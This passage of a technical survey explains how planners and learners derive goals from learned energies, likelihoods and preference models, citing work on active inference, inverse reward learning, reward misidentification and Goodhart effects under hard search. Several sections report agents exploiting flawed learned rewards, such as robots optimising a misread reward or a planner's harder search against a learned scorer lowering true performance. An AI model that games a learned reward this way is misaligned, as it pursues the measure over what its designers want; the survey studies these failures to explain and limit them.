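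They also tested the equivalence by translating several reward schemes into matching preferences and comparing active inference with Bayesian reinforcement learning, which also keeps track of its uncertainty. The agents had to fetch a frisbee on a frozen lake, represented by a grid of nine squares. One of two squares held the frisbee and the other held a hole, and reaching the frisbee scored 100. With a reward for the frisbee and a penalty for the hole, the two methods averaged 99.5 and 99.8, respectively. With only the penalty, both scored zero because they avoided both squares, so writing the task as a preference did not protect the agent from an incomplete specification.

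Active inference did better when the frisbee and the hole changed places during the test, scoring 98.9 against 64.4. But its world model already allowed for two layouts, so it could infer a swap after one episode. Sajid and colleagues accept that a reinforcement learner with a richer model might behave similarly.

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) conclude that choosing a preference distribution is effectively the same as designing a reward function. That seems right for the preference term. The information term adds something more, though a designer could also add an exploration bonus to an ordinary reward.

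Control as inference makes the connection between reward and probability differently. It adds a yes-or-no variable Oₜ, meaning "this step is optimal", with

P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

and asks which trajectories are probable given that every step was optimal. The answer is the planning distribution from the first section, at temperature 1. The reward enters through the likelihood of Oₜ, while in active inference it enters through the prior over observations. Mazzaglia and colleagues point out that setting the two log-probabilities equal lets an active inference agent use an existing reward function.

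The numbers still mean different things. In active inference, 0.9 is the share of outcomes in which the agent expects a full cup, while in control as inference it is the chance that a step counts as optimal if the cup is full. The two methods can also treat chance differently. Without the information-gain term, the 50 per cent route has a cost of 1.20 in active inference, but only −log(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.69 for a control-as-inference planner with the optimism about chance described in the first section.

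### The dark room

A long-standing objection to active inference is that an agent that minimises surprise ought to find a dark, silent room and stay there, since everything in it is easy to predict. Defenders of the theory have two main replies.

Surprise depends on the agent's own model, so an animal whose model predicts regular meals would find starving in the dark very surprising. Expected free energy also rewards information. Mazzaglia and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to handle objects in a dark room and first looks for the light switch.

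The second reply works only while there is something to learn. Suppose an agent can observe darkness or one of four views of a lit room, and gives all five a preference of 0.2. Any of these observations adds log 5 = 1.61 to G. Staying in the dark provides no information, so G stays at 1.61. If the four views are equally likely and each reveals a different hidden state, turning on the light provides log 4 = 1.39 of information, which lowers G to 0.22. Once the agent knows which state the room is in, the light provides no more information and G is 1.61 either way. Sajid and colleagues expected that an agent with flat preferences on a frozen lake that never changes would likewise eventually know everything about it and stop behaving purposefully.

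That leaves the first reply, which puts the meals into the prior. Evolution may have done this for animals, but somebody has to do it for a robot. Torresan and colleagues make the general point that minimising free energy does not by itself produce goal-directed behaviour.

### Preferences learned from experience

An agent can also learn its preferences. In Sajid and colleagues' method, each outcome starts with a count of 1, every observation adds 1 to the count of the outcome observed, and the preference for an outcome is its share of the total. With three possible outcomes, each preference starts at one third. If the agent then observes the hole ten times, its preference for the hole rises to 11/13, or 85 per cent, and the cost of the hole falls from 1.10 to 0.17.

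On the frozen lake, an agent that fell into the hole stayed there until the episode ended, so it kept observing the hole and came to prefer it. The paper paraphrases this agent's conclusion as "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". Agents that happened to reach the frisbee came to prefer that instead. When the agents learned about the lake and their preferences together, curiosity led them to explore at first, but after five trials they went straight to the hole.

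Sajid and colleagues consider such an agent successful because they judge it by whether it keeps behaving consistently. They grant that this is undesirable if the aim is to solve a problem set in advance. A planner's designer nearly always has that aim, but here chance events early in the agent's experience determined the specification.

### Preferences learned from experts

In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) learned the preferences from an expert. They trained a network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from expert runs to estimate p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ), the probability that an expert who observes oₜ will observe oₜ₊₁ next. They used the logarithm of this probability, plus an information term, as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learner.

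This helps when an agent must first move away from its goal to reach it. In the mountain car problem, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope. A single preference centred on the hilltop penalises that move, and agents using it learned very little, while agents with the expert's preferences learned the task. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where the agent stays close to its starting position, the single preference only slowed learning.

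The learned preferences did about as well as behavioural cloning on the mountain car task and somewhat worse on the pole task. The information term made no significant difference, though agents on the pole task learned faster at first without it. Shin and colleagues suggest that this term is unstable before the agent has a good world model.

The learned preference has the same form as Du and colleagues' energy over pairs of states, but expert transitions also show where the expert was heading. Because those transitions depend on both the expert's aims and the car's physics, the preference may not suit a car with a stronger engine. The same is true of an energy learned by implicit behavioural cloning.

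### Soft, hard and shaped goals

Torresan and colleagues compared four handwritten preferences in a nine-square grid. The agent had four moves to reach the opposite corner, and only 6 of its 256 possible plans got it there. A hard goal put nearly all the preference on one square, while a soft goal spread it according to distance from the goal. A shaped goal set a different preferred square for each time step, and so described a route. Ten agents of each kind trained for 200 episodes.

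| Preference | Agents reaching the corner |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All of them from episode 8 onwards |
| Soft, shaped | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
| Soft, unshaped | A sharp drop near episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes |
| Hard, unshaped | Similar, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

Shaping worked best, but the designer had to know a route already. Agents with shaping also learned less about the rest of the grid. The agents without shaping eventually found all six routes, which might help them if something blocked one.

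The agents failed because they often assigned lower risk to plans that failed than to plans that worked. They had rarely tried the failing plans and did not know where they led. Suppose the preference is 0.92 for the goal square and 0.01 for each of the other eight. A familiar plan that reaches the goal on the last of four moves spends three steps on squares with a risk of 4.61 each, for a total of 13.9 over the four moves. If the agent has no idea where an untried plan leads, it spreads its prediction evenly over the nine squares. The risk is then 1.91 per step, or 7.6 in total, so the agent rates the untried plan as less risky.

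An ordinary average cost would have ranked these two plans correctly, at 13.9 against 16.4. The error comes from matching distributions, because a vague prediction is closer to a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square is. Torresan and colleagues note that this also pushes agents to try neglected plans and learn where they lead. Trying them is harmless in a small grid, but there might be good reasons why a robot has never tried a plan.

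### JEPA planning as active inference

Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, apply this theory to the planners of the previous section. Suppose the prior preference is a bell curve around the goal's representation z_g:

P(o | C) ∝ exp(−‖f(o) − z_g‖² / 2σ²)

where f is the encoder. The negative logarithm is the squared distance to the goal divided by 2σ², plus a constant. The latent goal cost is therefore the preference term of expected free energy. Arnez and Gomez-Villa prove that the correspondence is exact if the encoder has small constant noise and the representations follow a bell curve of equal width in every direction. The loss term that keeps LeWM's representations spread out pushes them towards that shape.

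The other terms of expected free energy match JEPA planners less closely. No current JEPA planner computes the information that a plan would give about future states. Some planners use the disagreement among several copies of the predictor, which Arnez and Gomez-Villa identify with information about the world model. But expected free energy subtracts this disagreement, so it favours plans for which the copies' predictions differ, while a planner that adds disagreement as a penalty avoids them.

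The paper contains no experiments, and its result does not make latent distance a better guide to the goal. Arnez and Gomez-Villa point out that a preference is different from the remaining cost of reaching the goal, which can depend on the direction of travel. They also rely on an earlier proof that latent distance tracks distance in the world's true state. That proof applies only when the representation has as many dimensions as the true state, but LeWM's representation has 192 dimensions, while the agent's position in TwoRoom has two coordinates. If the latent cost is a preference, the agent prefers to be in the false valleys on the TwoRoom map.

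## Why a likely future is not always a wanted one

In active inference, a designer can write the preferred outcomes into the prior. When a model learns its prior from recordings instead, nobody specifies those preferences, and a planner that minimises the energy treats the most likely future as the wanted one. The most likely future may not be the wanted one even when the model fits its data perfectly, so more data of the same kind won't necessarily help.

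### Common, but not sought

A state can be common in recordings because people sought it, or because the world produces it anyway. Suppose a camera films people taking coffee to the right-hand table, and also films the same kitchen on ordinary days. The cup's share of time in each place gives these energies:

| Where the cup is | Coffee trips | Ordinary days | Energy from the trips | Energy after dividing |
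|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the counter | 55% | 95% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| On the right-hand table | 40% | 2% | 0.92 | −3.00 |
| On the floor | 5% | 3% | 3.00 | −0.51 |

The cup spends most of a coffee trip on the counter, being filled, so a planner that minimises the plain energy leaves it there. The last column gives the negative logarithm of each trip share divided by the corresponding share on ordinary days, which serve as the base distribution. With this energy, the right-hand table has by far the lowest value. Contrastive training learns the ratio of the two shares when the ordinary days supply the negative examples.

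For whole trajectories, there is a case in which the division is exactly right. If people follow the planning distribution from the first section, p(τ) = p₀(τ) exp(R(τ)/λ)/Z, then

λ log (p(τ) / p₀(τ)) = R(τ) − λ log Z

which is the total reward minus a constant. For a single state s, the same ratio is

p(s) / p₀(s) = ⟨exp(R(τ)/λ)⟩ / Z

where the average covers the default trajectories that pass through s. This is high for anything that tends to accompany success. If people leave the cupboard open whenever they fetch a cup, an open cupboard gets a low energy, and a planner may open it for no reason.

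The bottom row of the table has a different fault. After the division, the floor has a lower energy than the counter, because people drop more cups when they are carrying them. The formula assumes that people choose among trajectories, but they drop cups by accident. Dividing by a base removes what would have happened anyway, but it can't separate what people wanted from the side effects and accidents of trying to get it.

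The base also has to match the recordings in everything except the task. If the ordinary days were darker than the recordings, the ratio would favour bright light. In generative adversarial imitation learning, the base is the robot's own behaviour. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the classifier often picks up differences between robot and expert that have nothing to do with the task.

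### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, more than one reward always fits the observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards that make a given behaviour optimal.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined, even in unlimited amounts. One change that demonstrations cannot reveal is potential shaping, which replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

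R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any function of the state, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts each later step. A robot gains a bonus when it enters a state with a high Φ and loses it later, so the best behaviour over an infinite future stays the same.

A planner with a short horizon may leave out some of the later losses that offset an early gain. Let γ be 0.99, let Φ be 50 in the kitchen doorway and 0 elsewhere, and let delivering the coffee earn 10. Entering the doorway earns 49.5, and each step spent there loses 0.5. If the robot stays there forever, the discounted total is zero. But a planner that looks 20 steps ahead counts only 19 of those losses, so it values waiting in the doorway at 40.9. If the table is 15 steps beyond the doorway, the robot never delivers the coffee.

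Skalse and colleagues found roughly the following for the main kinds of data. "Random errors" are errors that become less likely the worse they are, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

| Data | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal agent | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations with random errors | Potential shaping, and how the reward is split among an action's possible outcomes |
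| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with random errors | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state |
| Comparisons of any pieces of trajectories, with random errors | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
| The same comparisons, without errors | The scale as well, and sometimes more |

A judge who sometimes prefers the worse of two trajectories gives more information than one who never does, because how often the judge errs shows how close the trajectories are in value.

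Much of this ambiguity is harmless to a robot that computes an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from, since the remaining rewards mostly lead to the same behaviour. In a new environment, it can lead to the wrong behaviour. Suppose that carrying coffee across a rug causes a spill one time in ten. The true reward is −10 for a spill and 0 otherwise, an average of −1. A reward of +8 for a spill and −2 for a dry crossing also averages −1, so demonstrations with random errors can't be used to tell the two apart. On a thicker rug that causes a spill half the time, the true reward averages −5 and the false one +3, so a robot using the false reward would go out of its way to cross the rug.

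Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally. When the data don't determine how reward is split among an action's possible outcomes, the average learned reward could take any value for every action whose effects differ in the new environment. This qualifies the earlier point that a learned reward carries over to new dynamics when a learned policy doesn't. The proof assumes the reward can depend on the next state, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action avoids this particular problem. Data from several environments can also help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, studies when the reward can be recovered.

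### When people make systematic mistakes

More environments don't solve the problem if the demonstrator errs in ways that the algorithm doesn't expect. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour π as the output of a planner p, which includes all their biases, applied to a reward R:

p(R) = π

Only an agent's policy π is observable, not its reward R or the planner p that turns the reward into behaviour. Someone who keeps spilling coffee on laptops may want dry laptops but be clumsy, or may want wet laptops and spill the coffee on purpose. For every pair (p, R), reversing the reward and using a planner that minimises wherever p maximises gives another pair that predicts the same behaviour in every situation.

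Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior fails to identify what the person wants. Each explanation pairs a planner with a reward, and they measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both planner and reward leaves the behavior unchanged and adds very little to the program. Some of the simplest pairs are useless, such as one with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a reasonable one.

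They conclude that every method of inferring preferences needs an assumption about how people go wrong, and that observing behaviour can't supply it. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless, and people infer each other's preferences constantly. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most algorithms use one of three assumptions: people are optimal, they make random errors of the kind described above, or they maximise causal entropy. Habits fit none of these well. If someone who is trying to give up biscuits takes one nine times out of ten, fitting the random-error model at temperature 1 gives a biscuit a value log 9, or about 2.2, higher than no biscuit.

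### High accuracy for the wrong reason

A learned reward can rely on the wrong information in the data, even when the data contain enough of the right information in principle. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on simulated robots. For each task, they trained a reward on 52,326 comparisons judged by a program using a known true reward. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

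| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor policy training doesn't explain the failures, because each learned reward scored its own bad policy above the good one.

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The signed distance from spoon to mouth therefore predicted the comparisons about as well as the absolute distance, and the learned reward relied on the signed one. It kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast, because the reward had put a positive weight on the speed of a joint. Joint angles and speeds have no effect on the true reward, and leaving them out of the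 model's input improved the results greatly. But somebody has to know which features to leave out. (Policy training also pushed the robots into states far from the comparisons, a problem for "What harder search does to a learned score".)

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and relates it to a known failure in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Reward models for language models have a similar weakness, since they can reward the length or style of an answer (*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, 2026).

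One remedy is to ask people for reasons as well as choices. If the preferred box in every comparison is both large and red, a model may later rank a small red box above a large blue one. A judge who adds "because it is larger" makes clear that the choice was based on size. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains rewards on such explanations and reports significantly less of this confusion than with earlier methods.

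### The most probable point can be a strange one

The problems described so far come from what the data measure. Minimising the energy causes another problem, which is easiest to see with a distribution that isn't learned.

A point drawn from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions usually lies at a distance r close to 10 from the centre, and 99 per cent of such points lie between 8.2 and 11.8. The energy is r²/2, so a typical point has an energy of about 50, while the lowest energy, 0, is at the centre. The centre is e⁵⁰ times as dense as a typical point, yet the chance of a sample landing within a distance of 5 from it is about one in 10¹⁵, because that region has very little volume. The volume of a thin shell grows as r⁹⁹, so the probability of landing at distance r is proportional to r⁹⁹ exp(−r²/2), which peaks at √99, or about 9.95.

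Sampling from this energy at temperature 1 gives points near radius 10, and minimising it gives the centre. Lowering the temperature moves the samples toward the centre, since at temperature λ they lie near radius 10√λ. The radius is about 7.1 at λ = 0.5 and 3.2 at λ = 0.1.

This may do no harm, for example when the 100 numbers describe the tremor in a demonstrator's hand and the centre is a perfectly steady hand. It does harm when the variation is itself the behaviour. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a weighted coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, which practically never occurs. Similarly, if people in a video stand still in 60 per cent of the frames, and a model treats the frames as independent, its most probable video shows someone who never moves.

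World models built on diffusion have the same problem with their input noise. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer et al., 2026) searches for noise that makes a video world model show a robot's plan going wrong, such as by causing a spill. For driving, the noise has about a million dimensions. An all-zero noise vector has a very high density but is nothing like the noise used in training, so the search penalises vectors whose length is far from that of a typical sample. Length alone isn't enough, because a vector of 100 ones has a typical length for 100 dimensions, which is 10, but is obviously not random. The search therefore also penalises correlations between coordinates and an uneven frequency spectrum. With this method, the team detected 94 per cent of risky outcomes, up from 54 per cent.

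### The empty sentence

Language models provide a second case, with a different cause. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) searched for the most probable output of several models. This output was empty for 57.7 per cent of the inputs to a Chinese-English translation model and 70.7 per cent of the prompts to LLaMA-7B, a general language model.

Yoshida and colleagues show that this "bad mode" can occur in a perfectly trained model. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A bad output is the most probable one only if ε/10 exceeds (1 − ε)/20, so more than a third of the data would have to be bad. A scientific paper, however, might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. Each is so improbable that a bad output becomes the most probable one once ε exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰, a rate so low that someone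 sampling from the model would never see a bad output.

A planner that picks the plan with the lowest learned energy could choose to stand still. There are many good ways to carry a cup across a kitchen, so each one is rare in the training data, but there are very few ways to stand still. A handful of recordings in which the robot failed to start could therefore give standing still the lowest energy.

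Sampling is not always safer. If each word in a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake, a typical sample has ten mistakes and only about one in 38,000 has none, yet the most probable story is spelled perfectly. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives a more extreme example, in which a good image model is mixed with white noise so that 99 per cent of the samples are noise. This raises the energy of a real image by at most log 100, or 4.61, while the energies of different models can differ by thousands. Wherever the good model dominates, the rise is nearly the same for every image, so if a planner only compared such images, its comparisons would barely change.

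Minimising thus copes with messy errors that take many forms, while sampling copes with rare errors that take only a few. Yoshida and colleagues still minimise, but over a restricted set of outputs. When they fixed the length of the output to ensure a minimum of substance, the most probable translations and stories were nearly always good, provided the length was sufficient. The equivalent in planning is a constraint or goal term that excludes doing nothing, but designers can exclude only the bad modes they foresee.

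### Changing the units changes the minimum

For continuous quantities, the most probable point also depends on how somebody chose to record them. Let a robot's speed v be log-normal with parameters 0 and 1, so that log v is a standard Gaussian. Leaving out constants, the energies are:

| Speed (m/s) | Energy if the data record v | Energy if the data record log v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
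| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.72 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The most likely speed is 0.37 metres per second in the first case and 1 in the second, though the robot moves in exactly the same way. The probability of a range doesn't change: the speed is between 0.5 and 2 about 51 per cent of the time in both. But a density is probability per unit, and the units differ. If y is a new way of writing x, then

E(y) = E(x) + log |dy/dx|

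With several dimensions, the derivative becomes the determinant that measures how much the new coordinates stretch volume.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, under weak assumptions, a reversible change of coordinates can turn any distribution into a uniform one, in which every point has the same density. Another change, which needs to alter only one coordinate, can put the points in any order of density, including the reverse of the original. The paper is about detecting unusual data, but a planner that ranks futures by density depends on the choice of coordinates in the same way.

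An engineer wouldn't choose such coordinates on purpose, but an encoder's coordinates are learned in training, which may stretch the space around the cup and squeeze it around the laptop for reasons unrelated to the task. Theis and colleagues describe a special case for digital images. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a continuous model can raise its density without limit by putting ever narrower spikes on them. The usual fix is to add a little random noise to the pixels.

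Some comparisons avoid this problem. Dividing by a base distribution cancels the stretching, because the stretching affects both densities equally. S-JEPA, the planner that compares plans by how likely each one makes the same goal, is also safe in principle, because the stretching at that goal is the same for every plan. Comparing the densities of two different futures is not safe, and a planner does this when it minimises a plain energy.

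### VIPER: likelihood as the reward

Escontrela and colleagues put video likelihood to a direct test. Their method, VIPER, trains a model to predict the next frame of expert videos, then freezes it and uses it to reward an agent that learns by trial and error:

rₜ = log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + β × exploration bonus

The first term is minus the energy of the frame that the agent has just produced. The second is there because the authors knew about the coin. To behave like the experts, the agent's distribution over videos, q, has to match the model's, p, and

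KL(q‖p) = −⟨log p⟩_q − H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy, a measure of how varied the agent's videos are. Maximising likelihood takes care of the first term only. The exploration bonus stands in for the second, although it rewards novelty and not variety as such. When Escontrela and colleagues removed the bonus, the agent's behaviour collapsed.

With the bonus, VIPER worked well on 28 simulated tasks. On 15 control tasks and seven Atari games, it came close to agents trained on the true reward. It outperformed those agents on six robot-arm tasks, because the true reward there came only at the end of a long sequence of actions, while VIPER's came at every step. It also learned a task with a robot arm that never performed that task in the videos.

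The choice of videos helped a great deal. For the control tasks and games, the team trained expert agents on the true, handwritten rewards and kept the best 50 or 100 of 1,000 episodes. Nearly everything common in those videos was therefore something an agent had sought, so the handwritten reward still specified the task indirectly.

VIPER's difficulties follow the same pattern. In the robot-arm videos, little changes between frames, so the model gave high likelihoods to a still arm, and the agents rarely moved. Using every fourth frame fixed this. In the Pong videos, the experts' opponent never scored, and agents became erratic as soon as the scoreboard showed a point against them. Covering the scoreboard made them more stable. In both cases, the likelihoods matched the videos correctly, but a person had to decide which part of the videos mattered.

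The VIPER paper acknowledges that random events cause a further problem. If ten next frames are equally likely, even a perfect imitator receives a reward of log 0.1, or −2.3, while a scene in which nothing can happen earns 0. The agent has a reason to prefer predictable places, as in the dark-room problem in active inference. VIPER avoids the dependence on units because it turns images into discrete codes, which have true probabilities. But codes that were too small caused a similar problem by leaving out the ball in the Atari game Breakout.

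### From likelihood to certainty

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, found that VIPER's reward dropped sharply on expert videos that weren't in the training data, although the behaviour in them was just as good. They replaced the likelihood with the negative entropy of the model's own predictions:

r = ⟨log p(x̃ | recent frames)⟩

where the average is over next frames x̃ that a video diffusion model generates. The frame that actually comes next doesn't enter into it. The reward is high when the recent frames leave the model in little doubt about what follows, which tends to be the case for expert behaviour. After random behaviour, its predictions vary more.

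Diffusion Reward beat the best alternative by 38 per cent on seven gripper tasks and by 35 per cent on three tasks with a robotic hand. VIPER did worse than a plain novelty bonus. The paper suggests this was partly because VIPER's log-likelihoods varied so much in scale that they outweighed the exploration term. Swapping the parts one at a time showed that the better video model and the switch to entropy both helped.

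The new reward doesn't specify the task by itself either. The full formula adds a novelty bonus and a signal from the environment when the task is complete. On most tasks, the novelty bonus has a nominal weight of 0.95, against 0.05 for the learned term. The paper calls the completion signal crucial, and every method in the comparison received it. If predictable places attracted VIPER's agents, they should attract these agents even more, since the learned reward now measures only predictability.

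### From certainty to direction

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, use a video model to say what should change next, and then compare this with what the robot did. From recent frames and a written instruction, the model predicts where a successful run would be half a second later, in an encoder's representation. Let v be the predicted change and u the actual one. The reward is

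r = m cos(u, v) − 0.3(1 − m), with m = exp(−|log(‖u‖/‖v‖)|)

The cosine scores the direction of the change, and m scores its size. A robot that moves the right way but only half as far gets 0.35, and one that makes the opposite move gets −1. Standing still when it should move, which the likelihood rewards scored highest, now gets −0.3.

To test whether the reward could spot failure, Zhang and colleagues scored 400 runs of a real robot. They report the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, where 0.5 is guessing:

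| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Dream2Reward | 0.95 |
| ROBOMETER, which estimates progress and preference | 0.93 |
| Robo-Dopamine, which estimates progress | 0.41 |
| Denoising energy of Dream2Reward's own model | 0.46 |

The last row is the most direct evidence against using a raw energy. The network was the same, and only the method of getting a score from it changed. Within individual tasks the energy averaged 0.27, so it usually ranked failures above successes. The paper doesn't explain why, but it may be because stalled robots are easy to predict.

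The high scores need some caution because 200 of the 234 successful runs were human demonstrations, while a trained policy produced all 166 failures. A score that only distinguished human runs from policy runs would reach about 0.93. The reinforcement learning test doesn't have this weakness. On two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, agents trained with Dream2Reward succeeded nearly every time, while agents trained with Robo-Dopamine learned neither. In the microwave task, the checkpoints that Robo-Dopamine rated highest succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for those that Dream2Reward rated highest. These tests did not include VIPER or Diffusion Reward.

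Dream2Reward's angles and lengths still depend on the encoder's coordinates. The model also makes only one prediction per situation, from a fixed sample of noise. If the cup could go round either side of the table, the reward may penalise the side the model didn't predict.

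## What harder search does to a learned score

The three kitchen routes from earlier have true energies of 1, 3 and 5. A model whose training data contain hardly any laptops might give the third route, which passes the laptop, an energy of 0.5 instead of 5. At temperature 1, this error raises the route's probability from 0.02 to 0.59. At temperature 0.1, the model gives the route a probability of 0.99.

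| Temperature | Chance of passing the laptop | Average cost the model predicts | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search (all routes equally likely) | 0.33 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 3.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 4.97 |

As the search gets harder, the predicted cost falls and the true cost rises. With the right energies, the true cost would have fallen too, to 1.30 and then to 1.00. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found the same pattern in language models, where harder optimisation against a learned reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

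At temperature λ, overrating a plan by e multiplies its odds by exp(e/λ). The laptop route is overrated by 4.5, which makes it 90 times too likely relative to the others at temperature 1 and more than 10¹⁹ times too likely at 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that the gap between optimising the true reward and optimising a learned one grows exponentially with the error and with 1/λ.

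### Planning in a perfect simulator

Robot planners search again at every step, and their scorers often learn from only hundreds or thousands of comparisons. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured how much such a planner loses by relying on its scorer.

The planner is MPPI built around a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate demonstrations. At each step, it takes the next 20 actions the policy would choose, makes 256 noisy copies of them, and weights the copies by their scores. It uses the simulator itself for predictions, so world-model errors don't affect the results. The scorer is a small network trained on pairs of recorded clips with the Bradley-Terry loss. "Gentle" search uses a temperature of 3, and "hard" search uses 0.01.

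For two simulated walkers, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the labels came from crowd workers, who had compared 2,000 pairs of clips and agreed with the true ranking on 73 and 64 per cent of them. For a simulated arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate, a program that makes random errors supplied the labels. One of the authors also labelled 300 drawer pairs by eye, and was right on 97.6 per cent of the pairs that could be decided. The table gives true returns, with the number of successful runs in brackets for the learned scorers on the arm:

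| | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 program labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Planner, equal weights (no search) | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
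| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |

In every column, hard search with the learned scorer did worse than gentle search and worse than the cloned policy alone. It did worst with the scorer trained on human labels, where the return fell 76 per cent below the cloned policy's and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Yet this scorer agreed with 97 per cent of the human choices held out from its training, the highest figure of any scorer in the study.

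The true-reward row is the control, since it uses the same search with a perfect scorer. That search beat the cloned policy on everything except Hopper. On Hopper, hard search did worse than gentle search even with the true reward, because the hopper tended to fall over after the planner's 20-step horizon. The learned score therefore accounts for only part of the loss on Hopper.

Search against a learned scorer can also help. When the arm had to open a window, hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392 at every number of labels tried.

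A stronger optimiser gave worse results with learned scorers. Bakshi and Bose also tested a version of CEM that rates each plan by the average score from five scorers, plus a bonus where they disagree. It was the strongest planner when given the true reward, but with learned scorers it scored 68 on the plate task and never succeeded. Removing the bonus did not prevent the failure.

Hard search also lowered the learned scorer's return when the planner used a learned world model, so the perfect simulator doesn't explain the results either. On the drawer, the return with the learned scorer fell from 842 under gentle search to 650 under hard search, while hard search with the true reward reached 1,013. A scorer that worked from camera images had a held-out accuracy of 0.87, but hard search against it opened the drawer in one run out of ten.

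### How far off the estimate can be

Suppose the planner has N proposals at some state. Plan i has a true return Jᵢ, a learned score Ĵᵢ, and an error eᵢ = Ĵᵢ − Jᵢ. Without search every plan gets a probability of 1/N. With search plan i gets pᵢ, so its weight has changed by a factor of wᵢ = Npᵢ. The true gain from searching and the gain that the scorer predicts are

Δ = ⟨(w − 1)J⟩ and Δ̂ = ⟨(w − 1)Ĵ⟩

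where the brackets average over the N proposals. Subtracting one from the other gives

Δ̂ − Δ = ⟨(w − 1)e⟩ = ⟨(w − 1)(e − ⟨e⟩)⟩

The second step is allowed because w − 1 averages to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, so

|Δ̂ − Δ| ≤ σₑ √χ², with χ² = ⟨(w − 1)²⟩

Here σₑ is the standard deviation of the error across the proposals. An error that all the proposals share doesn't change the weights, so it drops out. The other factor, √χ², measures how far the search has moved the weights from equal. It is zero without search and about 16 when the planner puts all the weight on the best of 256 plans.

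In the kitchen, the errors in return are 0, 0 and 4.5, with a spread of 2.12. Choosing the laptop route outright makes √χ² equal to 1.41, so the estimated gain can be wrong by at most 3. The model predicts a gain of 1, because its cost falls from 1.5 to 0.5, but the true cost rises from 3 to 5, a gain of −2. The difference is exactly 3, so no smaller bound would hold in general. The error is largest when the model overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight that plan receives.

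### The temperature at which to stop

If all a designer knows is that the error spread is at most σ, the gain that the planner can guarantee is

Δ̂ − σ√χ²

Bakshi and Bose prove which weights make this as large as possible. They are not MPPI's exponential weights but

wᵢ = max(0, (Ĵᵢ − c)/λ)

where c is set so that the weights average one. Plans that score below c get no weight, and above c the weight rises in a straight line.

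These weights also maximise Δ̂ − λχ²/2, which shows where to stop. As the temperature falls, each further unit of √χ² raises the estimated gain by λ√χ² and costs σ in the guarantee. The best temperature is the one at which the two are equal:

λ√χ² = σ

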